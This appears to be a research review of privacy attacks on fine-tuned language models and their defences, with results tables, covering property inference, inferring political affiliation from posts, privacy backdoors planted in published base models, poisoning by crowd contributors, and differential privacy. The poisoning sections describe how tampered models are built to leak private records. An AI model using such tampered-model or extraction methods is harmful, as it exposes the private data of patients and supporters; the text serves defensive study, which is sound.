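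Researchers have tested two kinds of property inference attack, which estimate what share of a model's fine-tuning data has a given property. In a generation attack, the attacker has the model write many new conversations and counts how many have the property. This works because a model fine-tuned mostly on women's questions tends to write women's questions. A word-frequency attack requires more knowledge. The attacker trains comparison models on similar data in which the share is known, learns how the share affects the words those models use, and applies the result to the target model.

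The table gives the average error of the generation attack on Llama-3, in percentage points. One version was trained on whole conversations and the other only on the doctors' replies.

| Property | True share | Error, whole conversations | Error, doctors' replies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female patients | 30% | 0.6 | 23.6 |
| Female patients | 50% | 1.3 | 5.8 |
| Female patients | 70% | 1.3 | 14.0 |
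| Mental disorders | 5.1% | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Digestive disorders | 12.7% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Childbirth | 10.6% | 4.6 | 7.7 |

Training only on the doctors' replies hid the patients' gender fairly well, because patients mostly reveal it in their questions. The word-frequency attack partly overcame this, with errors of 7 to 11 points. Leaving out the questions did little to hide the diagnoses, which both patients and doctors discuss.

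The diagnosis errors look small partly because the true shares are small. Without fine-tuning, Llama-3's estimate for mental disorders would have been only 3.5 points off. The error for childbirth is over 40% of the true share even in the better case.

Neither this study nor its 2026 sequel tested political affiliation, and apparently no published study has done so for a language model. Huang and colleagues mention the distribution of opinions in a news dataset only as future work. Political affiliation might be harder to recover than gender, which appears in common words such as "his" and "her". A shift in a model's own political leaning is not a reliable sign of the affiliations in its training data, since Graham and colleagues found that balanced economics answers could move GPT-4.1 to the right.

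An estimate from property inference does not identify anyone, but it can harm a group or an organisation. A company may not want competitors to know that most of its customers are poor, and a charity that presents itself as non-partisan may not want outsiders to know that nearly everyone who contacts it supports one party.

The same team proposed a defence in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026). The developer chooses a proportion that outsiders may see, such as 50% women, and trains the finished model further until the conversations it generates match that proportion. This leaves the original dataset unchanged.

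On Llama-1 trained on whole conversations, the defence raised the generation attack's average error from 3.5 points to 17.4 with one training method and 13.6 with another. Both are worse than always guessing 50%, which would be off by 13.0 points. The word-frequency attack's error rose only from 3.3 points to 6.9 and 8.2, which still beats guessing. The defence changes how often the model writes as a woman, but some words remain linked to the original share of women. The quality of the model's medical answers hardly changed.

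### Guessing politics from ordinary posts

Attribute inference is the only method here with direct evidence about political affiliation. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B guessed whether people were Republicans or Democrats. The people were 3,511 Debate.org users who had stated their party and 1,992 Reddit users whom the researchers classified by their activity in partisan communities.

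GPT-4o scored 0.80 for Reddit users and 0.69 for Debate.org users when it saw only their posts outside political categories. The measure penalises both missed and mistaken identifications, and random guessing would score 0.5. With only one user's comments from a single Reddit community, the model scored 0.61. It did much better when the researchers combined its guesses about each person and kept only the ones it was most confident in.

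On Debate.org, arguments about religion revealed people's political leanings almost as well as arguments about politics did, while arguments about sport, music and films revealed less. The guesses remained accurate after the researchers removed posts that might have contained hidden political content. They probably relied on the same associations that let Graham and colleagues move a model to the right with conversations about country music.

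The Reddit figure may be too high for ordinary users, because Lee and colleagues chose people whose comments were popular in partisan communities. But GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and newer ones may well do better. A developer can't prevent this kind of inference by protecting its training data, because the evidence is in the person's own posts.

### Poisoning that makes a model leak more

An attacker can also poison a model to learn about other people's data. *Truth Serum* (2022) reported that poisoned training data improved membership inference by a factor of ten to a hundred in experiments on image classifiers. *Privacy Backdoors* (2024) applied the idea to pretrained models that anyone can download.

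In this version, the attacker alters a base model and publishes it, and a hospital or political party downloads it and fine-tunes it on private records. The altered starting point makes fine-tuning fit the model unusually closely to those records but less closely to similar texts outside the dataset, so membership tests become more accurate.

Rashid, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Forget to Flourish*, tested such an attack on Llama-2-7B, now an old model. On a dataset containing personal details, the best test caught 19% of members on an unaltered model and 62% on an altered one, at a 1% false-positive rate. The attacker could extract 8 of 500 records with personal details word for word from the unaltered model, and 32 from the altered one. For news summaries, the number rose from 93 to 177.

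The researchers call the attack stealthy because, after fine-tuning, the altered model predicts ordinary text about as well as an untampered one. This was true for the news summaries, but on the dataset with personal details the model predicted text less well, with perplexity rising from 9.2 to 11.0. A developer who also fine-tuned a trusted model might notice the difference. The attacker also had to know in advance which texts to test for. When the developer trained a small add-on instead of the whole model, the attack identified only 11% of members, compared with 7% without tampering.

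Later attacks need less prior knowledge. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes how the maker of a tampered base model can recover the private queries someone else used to fine-tune it, just by prompting the fine-tuned model.

An ordinary contributor can increase leakage without altering the base model. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, an attacker could extract 2.4% of other contributors' questions almost word for word from Qwen2.5-14B, and 50 planted examples raised that share to 8.8%. For Llama-3.1-8B, on another dataset, the share rose from 1.9% to 5.9%. The questions were about mathematics and programming, but an organisation that collects supporters' conversations in the same way would face the same risk. It couldn't rely on filters to catch planted examples, so it would also have to limit what the finished model can reveal.

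### Fewer copies, fewer passes and limited outputs

The simplest protection is to train on each text less often. Experiments by Banaei and colleagues and by Hayes and colleagues showed that extra copies and extra passes through the data both make members easier to identify. Repetition also makes extraction easier. Rashid and colleagues could extract 32 of 500 records with personal details from their altered model when the fine-tuning data contained one copy of each, 245 with five copies and 430 with fifteen.

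Deduplication seems to matter less for some kinds of text. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, counted exactly how often sentences from six classic novels appeared in the training data of OLMo 2. A simple loss test was no better at detecting sentences with hundreds of copies than sentences with fewer than ten. Its AUC was about 0.60 for ordinary sentences and 0.83 for famous lines, which had a median of about 1,200 copies. The higher AUC may not come from copying alone, since famous lines are familiar in other ways.

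These results are compatible because the tests differed. Nik Khah's sentences had 10 to 16 words, and the loss test had no reference model, whereas Banaei and colleagues tested whole scientific papers against a nearly identical reference model. Removing duplicates therefore protects best against a well-equipped tester. It still leaves one copy in the data, and it can't help someone whose message appeared only once.

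A developer can also make a model harder to test by having it return only text, without word probabilities. But the generation attack on ChatDoctor needed only text, as did the extraction of other contributors' questions. Withholding probabilities also doesn't protect a model whose weights are public.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what any test can learn, including tests that nobody has invented yet. A training method satisfies it if, for any two datasets that differ in one record, every possible outcome meets this condition:

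P(outcome with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without the record) + δ

ε (epsilon) limits how much one record may change the probabilities, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for exceptions. In the usual method, the developer caps each example's influence at every training step and adds random noise.

A membership test's verdict is one of these outcomes, so the condition also limits the test's true-positive rate, the share of members it catches. *DIME* (2026), a paper on image generators, gives the resulting limit:

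true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

If ε = 1 and the false-positive rate is 1%, no test can catch more than 2.718 × 0.01, or about 2.7%, plus δ, of members without raising more false alarms.

*Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) derives a related limit on how certain a tester can become. If the tester starts from even odds and δ is zero, the probability of membership can't exceed 1/(1 + e^−ε). Both columns of the table leave out δ.

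| ε | Most members a test can catch at 1% false positives | Greatest certainty, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 62% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 88% |
| 4 | 55% | 98% |
| 8 | No useful limit | 99.97% |

Under differential privacy with ε = 1, a tester who starts out 1% confident that a record is in the training data can become at most about 2.7% confident. This guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 8, a common value in experiments, the limit for the same tester is about 97%.

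Differential privacy can protect data much better in practice than it guarantees. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Pythia 1B with and without differential privacy and applied a strong membership test. Without differential privacy, the average AUC was 0.98 for text unlike the pretraining data and 1.00 for text like it. At ε = 8, they fell to 0.73 and 0.78, and a simpler test fell almost to the level of guessing. An AUC above 0.7 still means that the model leaks a good deal to someone who can train a comparison model on similar data.

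Protection also depends on what counts as a record. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained with ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. If a document appears several times, each copy counts as a separate record, and the same applies to messages written by one person. For ten records with δ at zero, the factor in the limit rises from e^ε to e^(10ε), which is about 22,000 at ε = 1. To protect its supporters, a party would have to treat everything one person wrote as a single record.

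The differential privacy guarantee doesn't depend on the base model, so it also covers private records used to fine-tune a tampered one. In a test by Rashid and colleagues, fine-tuning with ε = 10 reduced the strongest attack's AUC from 0.86 to 0.61. The guarantee doesn't cover the base model's pretraining data unless the developer also used differential privacy in pretraining.

Differential privacy also does little against property inference. It hides whether one patient was in the dataset, but a differentially private model can still reveal that 70% of the patients were women.

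### What private training costs

The noise that hides individual records also makes a model worse. Rashid and colleagues found that perplexity rose from 68 to 101 at ε = 10, which they regard as almost unusable. According to *VaultGemma*, Google's model trained with such noise performs about as well as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. It answered 11% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 40% for the non-private Gemma 3 of the same size. But the developers found no memorised passages when they checked about a million training samples, whereas every earlier Gemma model had memorised some.

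Private fine-tuning also reduces factual accuracy. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J 6B on Wikipedia articles. These included 124 about AI, most of them on subjects too recent for the model to have learned in pretraining. They then had the model write articles on those subjects and checked the claims.

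| Model | Correct claims about AI subjects |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% |
| Fine-tuned without differential privacy | 37.7% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6% |

At ε = 8, the model was no more accurate than before fine-tuning. The drop at ε = 16 could be due to chance in this test, though human raters also found more unsupported claims in that model's articles. The privately trained models wrote false statements instead of just leaving out what they had failed to learn, perhaps because the noise spreads probability across more of the possible next words.

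Ramesh and colleagues also found that a fact has to appear several times in the training data before a privately trained model learns it. A political chatbot trained this way could lose details about a minor candidate that appear in only one or two documents, while retaining the positions of large parties. By the same reasoning, private training would reduce the influence of a single planted document but offer much less protection against a campaign that plants hundreds.

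### When privacy makes audits harder

Protecting the people in a dataset can also protect a developer from scrutiny. Measures that prevent anyone from detecting one person's message in the training data also prevent them from detecting a single propaganda article. Limiting users to a model's text output creates the same conflict. Marek and colleagues could not include GPT-4 or Gemini in their privacy audit, partly because those services do not return detailed word probabilities.

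The conflict is less severe for a large source than for a person. The guarantee weakens as a source contributes more records, so thousands of articles from one news site could leave a detectable trace even in a model that hides any single message. An auditor would still need good comparison texts, and the added noise would make the trace fainter.

Defences against property inference create a more direct problem, because they hide facts about the dataset as a whole. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use their method to conceal demographic biases in training data. A developer could also conceal political bias by fine-tuning a model mostly on one party's material and then training it to write as if the material had been balanced. Anyone who sampled its writing would get a false picture of the data. Regulators could avoid relying on what the public model leaks by letting auditors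 inspect the dataset itself under a duty of confidentiality.
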